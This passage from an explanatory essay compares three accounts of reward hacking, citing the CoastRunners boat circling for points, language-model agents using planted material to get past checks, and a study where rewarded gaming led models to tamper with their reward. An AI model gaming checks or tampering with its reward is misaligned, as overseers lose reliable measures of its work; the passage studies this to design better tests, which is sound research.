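Each of the three views can explain part of this. The optimality view correctly predicts the direction of the effect in the traffic and epidemic simulations, where stronger agents exploited flaws that weaker ones didn't. It can also help designers spot flaws before training. If OpenAI had asked beforehand what would earn the most points in CoastRunners, it might have noticed that the answer wasn't finishing the race. But this method looks for the most profitable flaw, and a real agent may exploit a less profitable one that is easier to find.

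On the reinforcement view, the boat hit targets, received points and became more likely to steer back to them, without needing any further aim. The language-model results are harder to explain this way, because the agents used planted material in tasks that were new to them. Supporters of this view can answer that training strengthened a general habit of getting past checks by any available route. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which rewarding simple forms of gaming led models to tamper with their reward. If so, a language model's nearby flaws include any that resemble flaws it exploited in training, even in a different task.

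The shortfall view makes the most specific prediction, that agents find the flaws their exploration is likely to reach. In the simple case of the corridor, one can calculate in advance that random play will meet the first mistake long before the second. Better exploration should expose more distant flaws, so an improved agent could start to exploit a reward that had seemed safe for years.

Nobody has tested this prediction properly, because the known cases are mostly flaws that agents found, such as the one that led a boat to go round in circles. Researchers don't notice the flaws that every agent missed, so these cases can't show what share of flaws agents find. CheatBench does count missed opportunities, but its designers placed the clues where an agent would probably come across them. A fairer test would place flaws of different sizes at known distances from an agent's usual behaviour,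 in environments small enough to compute the best return, and record which flaws the agent exploits as its return approaches the best.
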